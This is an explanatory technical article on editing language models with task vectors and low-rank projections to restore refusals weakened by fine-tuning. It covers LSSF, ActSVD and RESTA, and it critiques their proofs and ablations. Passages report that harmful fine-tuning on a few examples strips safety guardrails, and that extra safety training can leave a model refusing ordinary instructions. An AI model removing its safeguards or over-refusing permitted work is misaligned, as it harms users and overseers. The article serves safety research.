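# Low-rank subspace projection for editing language models with task vectors

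## Task vectors, singular values and projections

Low-rank subspace projection edits a language model by doing arithmetic on its weights, the numbers set by training. It starts from a task vector, the difference between the weights of two versions of the model, keeps only the part that lies along a few chosen directions, and adds that part to the model's weights or subtracts it from them. The main use so far is in safety. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on other material tends to weaken those refusals, and a projected task vector can restore them. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Low-Rank Safety Subspace Fusion, a method for this purpose.

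Restricting the edit to a few directions is attractive because it might preserve the model's other abilities. This works only if the directions that affect safety are largely separate from those that affect other abilities, and researchers disagree about whether they are.

### Weights, fine-tuning and LoRA

The models are transformers, which represent each piece of text as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers (its activations), and pass it through a stack of blocks. Most of the arithmetic happens in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix W with d_out rows and d_in columns to produce an output vector y = Wx, so each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers. Each block has four linear layers in its attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and two or three in its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position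 separately.

Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a very large body of text and trains it further on a smaller dataset, such as medical dialogues or news articles with topic labels. For a linear layer, this replaces W with W + Δ. Since (W + Δ)x = Wx + Δx, the layer still computes what it computed before and adds Δx on top, and everything that fine-tuning did to the layer is in Δ. (The tidy sum holds for one layer at a time. The altered output goes on into later layers, with non-linear steps in between, so the effect on the final text is not a sum of separate effects.)

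Full fine-tuning lets every entry of Δ vary, which takes a lot of compute and memory for a large model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take, and Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a new task requires has a low rank even though W does not. They froze W and trained only a product Δ = BA, where B has d_out rows and r columns, A has r rows and d_in columns, and r is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and r = 16, this means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the model begins unchanged. After training, BA can be added to W so that the model runs at its original speed. On GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice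 where the full rank was 12,288. They adapted only the attention matrices. The method has since been applied to the rest of the network, and *BaLoRA* (2026) describes it as adding a pair of thin matrices to each linear layer.

A LoRA update has rank at most r by construction, so finding that the update is low-rank is not evidence about the task.

### Adding and subtracting what a model has learned

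Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave the difference between two models its name and showed that one can reuse it. With θ_pre for all the weights of a pre-trained model and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning on some task, the task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre,

and an edited model has weights θ + λτ. The scaling factor λ is a single number that the experimenter picks on held-out data. Applied to the pre-trained model, λ = 1 gives back the fine-tuned model, a value between 0 and 1 goes part of the way, and a negative value moves away from the task. It is convenient to call τ a vector, though in practice it is a collection of matrices, one Δ for each weight matrix of the model, and the methods in later sections treat it matrix by matrix.

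Negation gave the most striking results. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly the model predicts, rose from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure. Training the model by gradient ascent to do worse on toxic text removed all toxic outputs but left the model unusable, with a perplexity above ten billion. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments gave 1.8% toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2, both worse than subtraction.

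Side effects were sometimes larger. In a large image classifier, negation cut average accuracy on eight target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and lowered accuracy on the control task, ImageNet, from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of the same size also lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9% but barely changed target accuracy, which suggests that the control loss depended on the size of the edit and the forgetting on its direction. Because λ can be chosen freely, the amount of forgetting reported also depends on how much loss researchers accept on other tasks. Later benchmarks set this limit in advance. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports the lowest target accuracy that a method reaches while the model keeps at least 95% of its control-task performance. Much of the work on safety repair sets no such limit, which makes its results harder to compare.

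Task vectors can also be added together. A model given the vectors of two image tasks reached, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models, and one given all eight reached 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues noticed that vectors from different tasks were nearly orthogonal (at right angles to each other), except when the tasks were related, such as three datasets that all involve recognising digits. They speculated that the vectors combine with little interference (an unwanted change in one ability caused by a weight change meant for another) because they are nearly orthogonal.

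The arithmetic works entry by entry, so both models must have the same architecture. All of these experiments used models that started from the same pre-trained weights. Large learning rates hurt performance, more so for the edited models than for the individual fine-tuned ones.

### The safety vector and safety drift

A safety vector is the task vector that leads from an unsafe version of a model to its safety-trained version:

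δ_safe = θ_safe − θ_unsafe.

Zhou and colleagues made a task vector for safety by fine-tuning safety-trained models for three passes on 500 harmful questions with harmful answers, then reversing the sign of the change in weights. They did this rather than compare a model before and after its safety training because safety is much easier to break than to create. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already shown how easy it is to break in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), where they removed the guardrails of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

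The shortcut makes the vector harder to interpret. A vector made this way undoes one particular harmful fine-tuning, which may not be the reverse of what the original developers did. It also reflects everything else the model learned from those 500 answers, including their style and length. Zhou and colleagues describe the vector as a mixture of a safety part and a part that suppresses general ability, and they project it to separate the two.

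Refusals can also weaken after fine-tuning on harmless data. Qi and colleagues found this effect, though weaker than under attack, when they fine-tuned Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They offered two reasons. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old training when new training overwrites it. The other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, since an instruction dataset pairs requests with obliging answers and nothing in it rewards refusing. Below, "safety drift" means the part of a later fine-tuning update that weakens refusals, and "correction" means the weight change added afterwards to cancel it.

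Neither reason explains why refusals degrade so much more than other abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that had complied with almost no harmful requests. After 100 harmless examples, the models complied with up to 85.7% of such requests, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, dropped by only about 10%. The damage was comparable whether the examples were chosen to conflict with safety the most, the least or at random, which counts against a popular explanation that a few odd examples are responsible. Guo and colleagues also decoded the models' intermediate activations as if they were final outputs. After fine-tuning, the scores of refusal words still rose through the layers, but the scores of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. This suggests that the model keeps its internal signal for refusing, but something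 near the output overrides it. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style opening halved the compliance rate without changing the weights, which is further evidence against the idea that the knowledge was gone.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that the first steps of fine-tuning may well avoid the directions that safety depends on, but that the curvature of the training objective then bends later steps into them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) briefly surveys other possible causes: safety training that reaches only the first few words of an answer, safety that depends on a sparse set of weights, and similarity between the new data and the original safety training data. Several of these explanations could be true at once. In all of them, the damage may be a small or concentrated change in the weights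 but a large change in behaviour, which makes a small, targeted repair conceivable.

### Singular value decomposition

To pick out a part of a weight change, one first has to break it into parts. Singular value decomposition (SVD) does this for any matrix. It writes

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the singular values σ are positive numbers in descending order, the vectors u all have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and so are the vectors v. Each term is a matrix of rank one. Applied to an input x, the term σuvᵀ measures how much of x lies along v, multiplies that amount by σ, and puts out the result along u. In the usual shorthand, it reads one input direction and writes one output direction. The number of terms is the rank of Δ.

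For example, the matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, −1) has two singular values. The larger is √8 ≈ 2.83, and its term maps the input direction (1, 1) to the first output coordinate. The smaller is √2 ≈ 1.41, and its term maps (1, −1) to the second output coordinate. Truncated SVD keeps only the r largest singular values and their vectors. With r = 1, it drops the smaller term and leaves a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0).

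The error of the truncated SVD is usually measured in the Frobenius norm ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The square of this norm also equals the sum of the squared singular values (in the example, 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 8 + 2 = 10). The Eckart–Young theorem, published in 1936, states that no matrix of rank at most r is closer to Δ in this norm than the truncated SVD, and that the squared error is the sum of the squared singular values left out. In the example, the rank-one truncation has a squared error of 2 out of 10, the smallest possible for a rank-one matrix.

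Even without LoRA, there is some reason to expect a few terms to approximate a task vector well. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) shows that under standard assumptions a task vector behaves like a gradient of the training loss, the direction in which a training step moves the weights, and gradients tend to be low-rank.

The theorem ranks directions by how much they contribute to the sum of squares. It doesn't address what a direction means or how removing it changes the model's answers. For the input (1, −1) in the example above, the large term contributes nothing, and the whole output, (0, 2), comes from the term that truncation removed. If the inputs that matter point along (1, −1), the best rank-one approximation is useless for them. Similarly, a language model's choice between refusing and complying can depend on a narrow margin between two words, and a small term may be enough to change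 it.

In a proof for LSSF, Zhou and colleagues argue that the part of a safety vector that suppresses general ability has no influence on safety and therefore does not appear among the principal components, the ones with the largest singular values. Eckart–Young does not support this inference, because a component that is large on the data at hand would be among the first that truncation keeps, even if it had nothing to do with safety. Whether the large directions are also the safety directions has to be tested empirically.

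### Projectors and energy share

Truncation uses the directions of Δ itself, but often one wants to keep the part of Δ that lies along directions found elsewhere. This requires a projector, P = UUᵀ, where the columns of U are r perpendicular unit vectors. Multiplying a vector by P keeps its component in the subspace that the columns span (the set of all their weighted sums) and removes the rest. Applying P twice gives the same result as applying it once, because UᵀU is the identity matrix I and so P² = UUᵀUUᵀ = UUᵀ = P. P is also symmetric, meaning P = Pᵀ. The complement I − P is the projector that keeps exactly what P removes.

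A weight change Δ can be projected on its output side or its input side. The product PΔ restricts the change's output directions, while ΔQ, where Q is a projector on the input space, restricts the input directions it acts on. When the columns of U are the top r output vectors u of Δ itself, PΔ is again the truncated SVD. Any other U generally gives a worse approximation of Δ, which may be fine because the aim is to keep only a chosen part of Δ.

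The Frobenius inner product of two matrices, ⟨A, B⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Divided by both norms it gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is how Ilharco and colleagues could call task vectors nearly orthogonal. The two halves of a projected change are exactly orthogonal, ⟨PΔ, (I − P)Δ⟩ = 0, and so their squared sizes add up as in Pythagoras' theorem:

‖Δ‖² = ‖PΔ‖² + ‖(I − P)Δ‖².

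We can therefore define the energy share as the fraction ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖² of the squared norm that lies in the chosen directions. For a single SVD term, this share is σ² divided by the sum of all squared singular values, so the two terms in the small example have shares of 80% and 20%.

An energy share is meaningful only relative to the share expected for a random direction. Springer and colleagues prove that a random direction in an n-dimensional space keeps about d/n of its squared length when projected onto a fixed d-dimensional subspace. For a weight change with 4,096 output directions and a projector that keeps 64 of them, this baseline is about 1.6%. A share of 5% would be about three times the baseline, while a share of 1.6% would not suggest any special relation between the weight change and the subspace. This result is also why people once expected harmless fine-tuning to be safe. If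 safety depended on few directions and updates were random, the updates would usually overlap very little with those directions.

Keeping a large share of a task vector's energy does not guarantee a large effect either. In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, on number theory. They then projected the task vector onto directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into interpretable features. The projection kept 2 to 3.5% of the vector's norm. (They call this energy, but the ratio is unsquared; as an energy share in the sense used here, it is roughly 0.04 to 0.12%.) Accuracy on number theory rose from 29.6% to 33.9%, which was not statistically significant, and the researchers attributed the weak result to the lost energy. However, the complete task vector,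 added to all 34 layers with its own tuned scaling, reached only 30.0%. The same unprojected vector reached 39.4%, a significant gain, when added to only 14 selected layers. In this experiment, the choice of layers mattered more than how much of the vector was kept.

### How experiments measure safety

The studies in later sections use three main measures to assess whether a repair has worked, all based on the model's answers. Each measure uses a list of harmful requests and a judge, usually another language model.

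The refusal rate is meant to be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Zhou and colleagues compute it on three lists, including AdvBench, which contains 520 requests for things like threats and help with cybercrime. Llama-Guard3-8B labels each response "safe" or "unsafe", and they count each safe response as a refusal. This method would probably also count responses that aren't refusals, such as gibberish or a news category in reply to a request for malware.

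Guo and colleagues define attack success rate as the fraction of harmful prompts for which the judge labels the response unsafe. If the prompts are the same and the judge has only two verdicts, this rate equals one minus the refusal rate as Zhou's group measures it.

A judged harmfulness score is finer. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate every response from 1 to 5. They report the average score and the harmfulness rate, the share of responses that score 5. Both are useful because an average of 3 could come from a model that half-answers every request (harmfulness rate 0%) or from one that refuses half the requests and fully answers the others (50%). Judges also differ, so scores from studies that used different judges are not comparable.

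None of these measures can detect a model that refuses too much, because every prompt on the lists is one it should refuse. A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every input would have a perfect refusal rate. This matters for safety vectors because they push a model towards refusing. When Zhou and colleagues gave Llama3.1-8B-Instruct extra training against jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into answering requests it would otherwise refuse), its refusal rate on AdvBench rose from 0.87 to 0.98. Its score on IFEval, a test of following ordinary instructions, fell from 81.65 to 35.01, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 69.14. The IFEval drop could mean that the model began to refuse ordinary instructions, or that it tried to follow them and failed. Finding out which requires sending it harmless requests, preferably some that sound alarming ("how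 do I kill a frozen process on my computer?"), and counting how many it refuses.

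## Building a low-rank projection from a model's activations

Projecting a safety vector with P = UUᵀ requires a set of directions to make up U. These could come from the truncated SVD of the safety vector itself, which gives the directions in which training changed the weights most. LSSF instead derives them from the activations of the safety-trained model as it refuses harmful requests. This procedure adapts ActSVD, which Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) developed in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* to find the parts of a chat model's weights that produce refusals.

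### ActSVD step by step

Wei and colleagues worked with two sizes of Meta's Llama2-chat. They gave the smaller one, with 7 billion weights, 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, collected responses that declined, and sampled 128 pairs of instruction and refusal as a calibration set (the small set of prompts and responses whose activations determine the subspace). For each weight matrix W they then proceeded as follows:

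1. Run the model on the calibration set and record the layer's input vector at every token of every response. Side by side as columns, these vectors form a matrix X with d_in rows.
2. Compute Z = WX. Each column of Z is the layer's output for one token.
3. Compute the SVD of Z and put its first r left singular vectors (the output directions u) into U.
4. Replace W with Ŵ = UUᵀW.

They skipped the prompt tokens because they wanted to know what the weights contribute to the response. The pairs average about 176 tokens, so X has at most about 22,500 columns. They changed the network one block at a time. After changing the seven linear layers of a block, they recomputed its outputs, so the inputs recorded for the next block reflected the change. A typical run on the smaller model took half an hour on one Nvidia A100.

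Among all matrices of rank at most r, Ŵ = UUᵀW changes the layer's outputs on the calibration set the least, meaning that it minimises ‖WX − ŴX‖². This follows from the Eckart–Young theorem. For any Ŵ of rank at most r, the product ŴX also has rank at most r, so it can't be closer to Z = WX than the rank-r truncated SVD of Z. The columns of U are the top r left singular vectors of Z, so this truncated SVD equals UUᵀZ = (UUᵀW)X. Since UUᵀW has rank at most r, it attains the minimum.

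The calibration data influence U only through XXᵀ, because the columns of U are eigenvectors of ZZᵀ = W(XXᵀ)Wᵀ. XXᵀ describes how strong each input coordinate is and how the coordinates vary together. ASVD, an earlier compression method that Wei and colleagues discuss, rescales each input coordinate by its typical size before the SVD but ignores how the coordinates vary together. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) also computes a covariance matrix for each layer, using prompts that trigger safe behaviour. Its method, GuardSpace, uses this matrix to split the pre-trained weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant components, freezes the first, and fine-tunes only adapters initialised from the second.

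A small change in one layer's outputs doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour, so it matters that Wei and colleagues also tested models with truncated weights. In the 7-billion-parameter model, removing the directions that contributed least to the output on refusals made the model somewhat harder to break with an attack that samples five answers and succeeds if any is harmful. The 13-billion-parameter model improved slightly, but only when they removed fewer than about 300 of 5,120 directions. This kind of low-rank approximation can therefore preserve refusals.

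The projection also keeps much that isn't specific to safety. Refusals are written in fluent English, so the directions that carry most of a layer's output during a refusal presumably carry grammar and vocabulary as well as the decision to decline. When Wei and colleagues removed only the strongest of 4,096 directions, average accuracy on six general tasks fell from 0.58 to 0.38. ActSVD ranks directions by the size of their output on safety data, not by their importance to safety alone, so Wei and colleagues also separated out the directions that ordinary instructions need.

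### A worked example

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, whose weight matrix W has rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). This matrix is a rotation. Both of its singular values are 1, so an SVD of W alone offers no reason to prefer one direction to another. Suppose the calibration set has two tokens, with input vectors (10, 0) and (0, 2). Then

Z = WX = [[8, −1.2], [6, 1.6]],

with singular values 10 and 2. The output directions are u₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8). The data now favour u₁ because the inputs are five times larger along the coordinate that W sends there. With r = 1, the projector is

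P = u₁u₁ᵀ = [[0.64, 0.48], [0.48, 0.36]],

and the best rank-one replacement for W is PW = [[0.8, 0], [0.6, 0]]. It reproduces the first token's output, (8, 6), exactly and turns the second token's output, (−1.2, 1.6), into (0, 0). The squared error is 1.44 + 2.56 = 4, the square of the singular value that truncation dropped, out of a total of 104.

### Directions from the weight change itself

Several methods use weight changes instead of activations. *LoX* (2025) computes the SVD of the change in weights from safety training and defines the safety subspace as the span of its top output directions. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) builds a correction from the first k singular terms of a safety update and reports that k = 20 is enough to restore a model's safety to its level before fine-tuning on harmful data. The decomposition itself needs no calibration prompts, but it ranks directions by how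 much the weights changed, regardless of whether those changes affect how the model processes its inputs.

The small layer shows how much this can matter. Let fine-tuning change its weights by Δ = [[0.1, 0], [0, 0.3]]. The effect on the calibration outputs is ΔX = [[1, 0], [0, 0.6]], so the smaller entry of Δ has the larger effect, because it meets the larger inputs. One can then project Δ onto a single output direction, and the choice depends on which matrix one decomposes:

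| Matrix decomposed | Top output direction | Share of Δ's energy kept | Share of ΔX's energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ, the weight change | (0, 1) | 90% | 26% |
| Z = WX, the layer's outputs | (0.8, 0.6) | 39% | 57% |
| ΔX, the change in outputs | (1, 0) | 10% | 74% |

The truncated SVD of Δ keeps nearly all of the weight change but only about a quarter of its effect on these inputs. The ActSVD direction preserves more of the effect in this example, but it isn't the best direction either, because it is optimal for approximating W. The best approximation of Δ on the calibration data requires decomposing ΔX. LSSF projects a weight change using directions from Z, as in the second row, so the Eckart–Young guarantee does not apply to its projection.

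### Directions from a contrast

Another way to find directions specific to safety is to compare harmful with harmless material. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does this for guard models, which are classifiers that label content as harmful or benign. It records activations for both classes, subtracts each class's own mean, stacks the results and adds scaled copies of the difference between the two means. The top singular vectors of this stack form its safety subspace. The paper describes these directions as the most discriminative between harmful and benign activations, which seems overstated. After the class means are subtracted, the stacked activations show only how prompts vary within a class. The contrast between classes comes from the added copies, so its influence on the subspace depends on their number and scale.

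*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) contrasts safe and unsafe answers using the features of a sparse autoencoder, each of which has a fixed direction in activation space. Its method, SAILS, measures how strongly each feature responds to safe and to unsafe answers, selects the features with the largest difference, and collects their directions. It then reduces these directions to the principal components that explain 80% of their variance and converts them to perpendicular unit vectors. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, SAILS chose from an autoencoder's roughly 16,000 features. The selected features included some with the automatic descriptions "moral judgments and ethical considerations" and "data privacy and user consent".

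SAILS uses this subspace to initialize a LoRA, not to project an update. It sets the starting values of the LoRA's matrix B to 16 of the directions, scaled to a tenth of their length, and then trains the LoRA to refuse harmful requests. Since the columns of B are the directions a LoRA can write to, this limits the output side at the start of training, while PΔ limits it throughout. On Gemma-2-2B, SAILS reached an average harmfulness score of 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 5, against 1.56 for a LoRA with the usual random start. Training rotated the subspace by 41 to 54 degrees, depending on the model, away from the directions with readable labels. When an extra penalty during training cut this rotation to about a quarter, the harmfulness score rose to 1.24.

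Wang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about recovering an r-dimensional safety subspace. Using the difference between the average safe and average unsafe activations gives an error (the Frobenius norm of the difference between the estimated and true projectors) of exactly √(r − 1), regardless of the amount of data. An ideal autoencoder can bring the error arbitrarily close to zero. The first result is close to a tautology, since one vector spans only one of the r dimensions. It also doesn't count against ActSVD, which can take any number of directions from the activations. The second result assumes that every concept has its own feature and that concepts unrelated to safety do not differ between safe and unsafe answers. Real refusals also differ from compliant answers in length and tone, so the selected features may include some that track style.

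### How LSSF builds its projector

Zhou and colleagues also use 128 harmful prompts, drawn from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two answers to each request. They choose requests whose answers are both labeled "unsafe", as a sign that the request itself is harmful. The safety-trained model writes the refusals. The calibration set contains no harmless prompts, so it provides no way to separate the directions for refusing from the directions for writing any answer. LSSF needs no block-by-block recomputation because it only extracts directions from the safety-trained model and doesn't change it.

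It then applies the projector to the safety vector, whereas ActSVD applies it to W. The safety vector is much smaller than W, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly and this vector comes from brief training on 500 harmful answers. U therefore mainly describes the whole layer's output during a refusal, to which the safety vector probably contributes little. The projection can fairly be read as a reasonable heuristic that keeps the part of the safety vector whose output lies in the directions the model already uses when it refuses. Zhou and colleagues prove that UUᵀW is optimal, but their proof does not show that projecting the safety vector this way is optimal.

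Their preparation of Z takes the method a further step away from the proof. From each column they subtract the column's mean, and they divide the result by the column's standard deviation. Their stated reason is that neurons differ in how sensitive they are to different texts. A column holds the outputs for one token, so after this step all tokens have output vectors of equal length, and the entries of each vector sum to zero. In matrix form,

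Z̃ = C W X D,

where C = I − 11ᵀ/d_out subtracts the mean (1 is a column of ones) and D is a diagonal matrix that rescales the tokens. The Eckart–Young theorem still applies, but to a different problem. The new U gives the best rank-r approximation of CW on the rescaled inputs XD, whereas the proof in the paper's appendix is about W and X.

In the worked example, standardising turns the column (8, 6), which has mean 7 and standard deviation 1, into (1, −1), and the column (−1.2, 1.6) into (−1, 1). The top direction is now (0.71, −0.71), and projecting the original Z onto it keeps under 6% of the energy, compared with 96% for u₁. The example exaggerates the effect because it has only two outputs, so subtracting the mean removes one of two dimensions. In a layer with 4,096 outputs it removes one of 4,096, and the larger consequence is probably that tokens with unusually strong activations no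 longer dominate the choice of directions. It is hard to tell whether standardisation helps, because Zhou and colleagues do not report results without it.

An exact SVD of a matrix with thousands of rows and columns is slow, and LSSF needs an SVD for every weight matrix. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a randomised algorithm from 2011 by Halko, Martinsson and Tropp. It multiplies Z̃ by a thin random matrix to get a small number of random mixtures of Z̃'s columns. These mixtures almost always span the strongest output directions, so an exact SVD within their span gives a good approximation with much less computation.

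### Choosing the rank by entropy

LSSF picks the number of directions r separately for every matrix. Let p_i be the energy share of direction i among the n directions of Z̃. A common rule keeps the smallest number of directions whose energy shares add up to some threshold, say 0.9. Zhou and colleagues replace the shares with the terms of Shannon's entropy. They define

H_r = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_r log p_r)

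and keep the smallest r for which H_r / H_n exceeds a threshold η. The complete sum H_n is low when one direction holds nearly all the energy and high when many directions share it evenly.

In the worked example, the energy shares of Z before standardisation are 100/104 and 4/104, or 96% and 4%. With natural logarithms, the first direction contributes 0.038 to the entropy and the second 0.125, so the first accounts for only 23% of the entropy. A 0.9 energy threshold therefore keeps only the first direction, while a 0.9 entropy threshold keeps both. The two directions span the two-dimensional space, so P is then the identity and the projection removes nothing.

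The tendency in this extreme example is general, because a direction's share of the entropy equals its energy share times −log p_i / H_n, which grows as p_i shrinks. The entropy rule therefore gives strong directions less weight than their energy share and weak directions more. At equal thresholds, it never keeps fewer directions than the energy rule, and it may keep many more. If one direction holds half the energy and a hundred others hold 0.5% each, a threshold of 0.5 keeps one direction under the energy rule and 45 under the entropy rule. Zhou and colleagues call η an information retention threshold, but η = 0.9 does not mean that the projector keeps 90% of the layer's output, and it doesn't measure how much of the safety vector survives. If the randomised SVD computes only the leading singular values, H_n omits the weak directions in the tail, so the retained rank also depends on how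 many values are computed.

### Weights that amplify the leading directions

After choosing r, LSSF multiplies each direction u_i by a weight

α_i = 1 + (α₁ − 1)(σ_i − σ_r)/(σ₁ − σ_r).

The experimenter sets α₁, the weight of the strongest direction. The weakest retained direction gets a weight of 1, and the others fall in between in proportion to their singular values. The matrix that LSSF finally applies is

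P′ = α₁²u₁u₁ᵀ + … + α_r²u_ru_rᵀ.

The weights enter squared because each direction appears twice in the product. With α₁ = 1.5, P′ multiplies whatever lies along u₁ by 2.25.

Zhou and colleagues call P′ a projection matrix, but it isn't a projector unless all the weights are 1, because applying it a second time multiplies the part along u₁ by 2.25 again. In the worked example, with both directions kept and α₁ = 1.5, the unweighted projector is the identity, while P′ = [[1.80, 0.60], [0.60, 1.45]]. It removes nothing and enlarges the part of the weight change along u₁. LSSF is therefore a combination of a filter and an amplifier, and a comparison between LSSF and an unweighted safety vector compares two strengths as well as two sets of directions. (The final edit also has an overall scaling factor, for which the paper uses the letter α again.)

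### What the ablations show

Zhou and colleagues varied η and the weight separately, measuring the fine-tuned model's refusal rate and its BLEU score on medical question answering, which measures word overlap with reference answers. With all weights at 1, refusals rose steadily as η increased. Above η = 0.8, the refusal rate approached 1.0, close to that of the safety-trained model, while BLEU changed only slightly. They then fixed η at 0.5, where the correction had been too weak, and raised the weight. Refusals rose again, and the rate came close to the safety-trained model's above a weight of 2.5, with little effect on BLEU. They used η = 0.9 and a weight of 1.5 for their tests across model sizes.

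The paper presents the second result as evidence that the left singular vectors capture the main direction of safety drift. The result fits that idea, but at a weight of 2.5 the strongest direction enters with a factor of 6.25, and a stronger push towards refusal might raise the refusal rate along any directions that contain part of the safety vector. The paper doesn't include the natural control, a random subspace with the same number of dimensions and a correction of the same size. The first ablation is similarly ambiguous. As η rises, P approaches the identity and the correction approaches the full safety vector, so refusals should increase whether or not the leading directions have any special connection to safety.

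The size of the calibration set mattered little between 32 and 512 samples. The test used Llama3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA fine-tuning on Yahoo Answers, a task of sorting questions into ten topics. Across that range, classification accuracy stayed at 0.63 or 0.64, and refusal rates on all three lists of harmful requests were 0.99 or higher. With 16 samples, accuracy dropped to 0.54, while refusal rates stayed at 1.00 on AdvBench and slipped to 0.93 and 0.94 on the other two lists. With 1,000 test questions, chance could explain a difference of 0.01 in accuracy but not one of 0.10. The poorly estimated subspace therefore hurt classification more than safety. This may be because almost any large share of the safety vector restores refusals, while sparing the classification task requires more accurate directions, but the evidence is only one run at one small sample size.

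### How many directions a layer needs

The retained rank differs a lot between matrices. At η = 0.9 in layer 15 of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, LSSF keeps a smaller share of directions for the attention query matrix than for the value matrix, and the shares differ by more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues interpret a low retained rank as a high density of safety information. On this reading, the query matrix is densest in the early layers and the attention output matrix in the deeper ones.

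Part of this has simpler explanations. In Llama 3.1-8B the query matrix has 4,096 outputs and the value matrix has 1,024, so the same number of directions is a four times larger share of the value matrix's outputs. Zhou and colleagues also compute the entropy from the layer's complete output on refusals and don't compare it with the entropy on ordinary text. A layer whose outputs vary in few directions on any text would therefore look dense in safety information by this measure.

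The figures also suggest that "low-rank" is a relative term here. If the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points, the value matrix must keep more than 300 of its 1,024 directions. By the baseline from the previous section, a projector of that size would keep about 30% of the energy of a random weight change. *Safety at One Shot* restores refusals with only 20 directions. The two numbers are compatible because LSSF's ranks don't measure how many dimensions safety has. They count the directions needed to describe everything a layer outputs while the model writes a refusal.

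Two other studies found that using too many directions can do harm. In SAILS, increasing the number of directions from 1 to 16 raised the share of safe answers on Gemma-2-2B from 86.2% to 96.8%, but increasing it to 32 lowered the share to 92.4%. The share of answers with the worst possible score rose from 2.6% to 6.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to noise directions outside the true subspace. However, a LoRA's rank also sets how many parameters it trains, so their test changes the adapter's capacity along with the subspace.

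The clearest case is SIFT, a method that Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Subspace Control* for training a model on two conflicting objectives, such as following instructions and refusing harmful requests. For each objective, SIFT takes the momentum matrix, a running average of recent gradients, and extracts its top K singular directions. It then makes the two sets of directions perpendicular to each other and uses the result to build the next training step. In safety training of Llama-2-7B, K = 64 preserved general ability but improved safety little, K = 192 gave the best balance, and using 512, 1,024 or all directions made both safety and general ability worse. When another model was trained to forget hazardous knowledge, K = 128 worked best and values above 256 made both forgetting and general ability worse. These optima are close to the number of directions that hold most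 of the momentum's energy, about 200 in the safety experiment and 120 in the forgetting experiment. Limiting K had no clear benefit in two other tasks, speech generation and the reduction of false statements.

They attribute the decline to interference from the extra directions. SIFT's construction suggests a more specific reason, which limits what the result implies for task vectors. SIFT discards the singular values and gives every direction it keeps the same weight in the training step. A direction that held a millionth of the momentum's energy then moves the weights as much as the strongest one, so a large K adds hundreds of steps along what is mostly noise. With a projector, by contrast, an extra direction in U adds only the part of the safety vector that already lay along it, and LSSF gives its weakest directions a weight of 1. With too many directions, an LSSF projector approaches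 the identity, and the correction approaches the unfiltered safety vector.

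## Restoring safety by adding a projected safety vector

Projecting a safety vector is worthwhile only if adding the whole vector harms the model. RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic) adds the whole vector, and Zhou and colleagues designed LSSF to avoid RESTA's side effects.

### RESTA adds the whole vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced RESTA. They assume that fine-tuning moves an aligned model by a useful task update minus some multiple of the safety vector:

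θ_ft = θ_safe + δ_task − λδ_safe.

Adding γδ_safe then leaves an error of (γ − λ)δ_safe, which vanishes when γ = λ. Nobody knows λ, so the experimenter must choose γ by trial and error. If γ is too small, some of the damage remains, and if it is too large, the model refuses more than it did originally.

Bhardwaj and colleagues got the safety vector from a deliberately unsafe copy of the aligned model, as Zhou's group later did. Comparing the model before and after its original safety training would have mixed helpfulness into the vector, because developers usually train safety and helpfulness at the same time.

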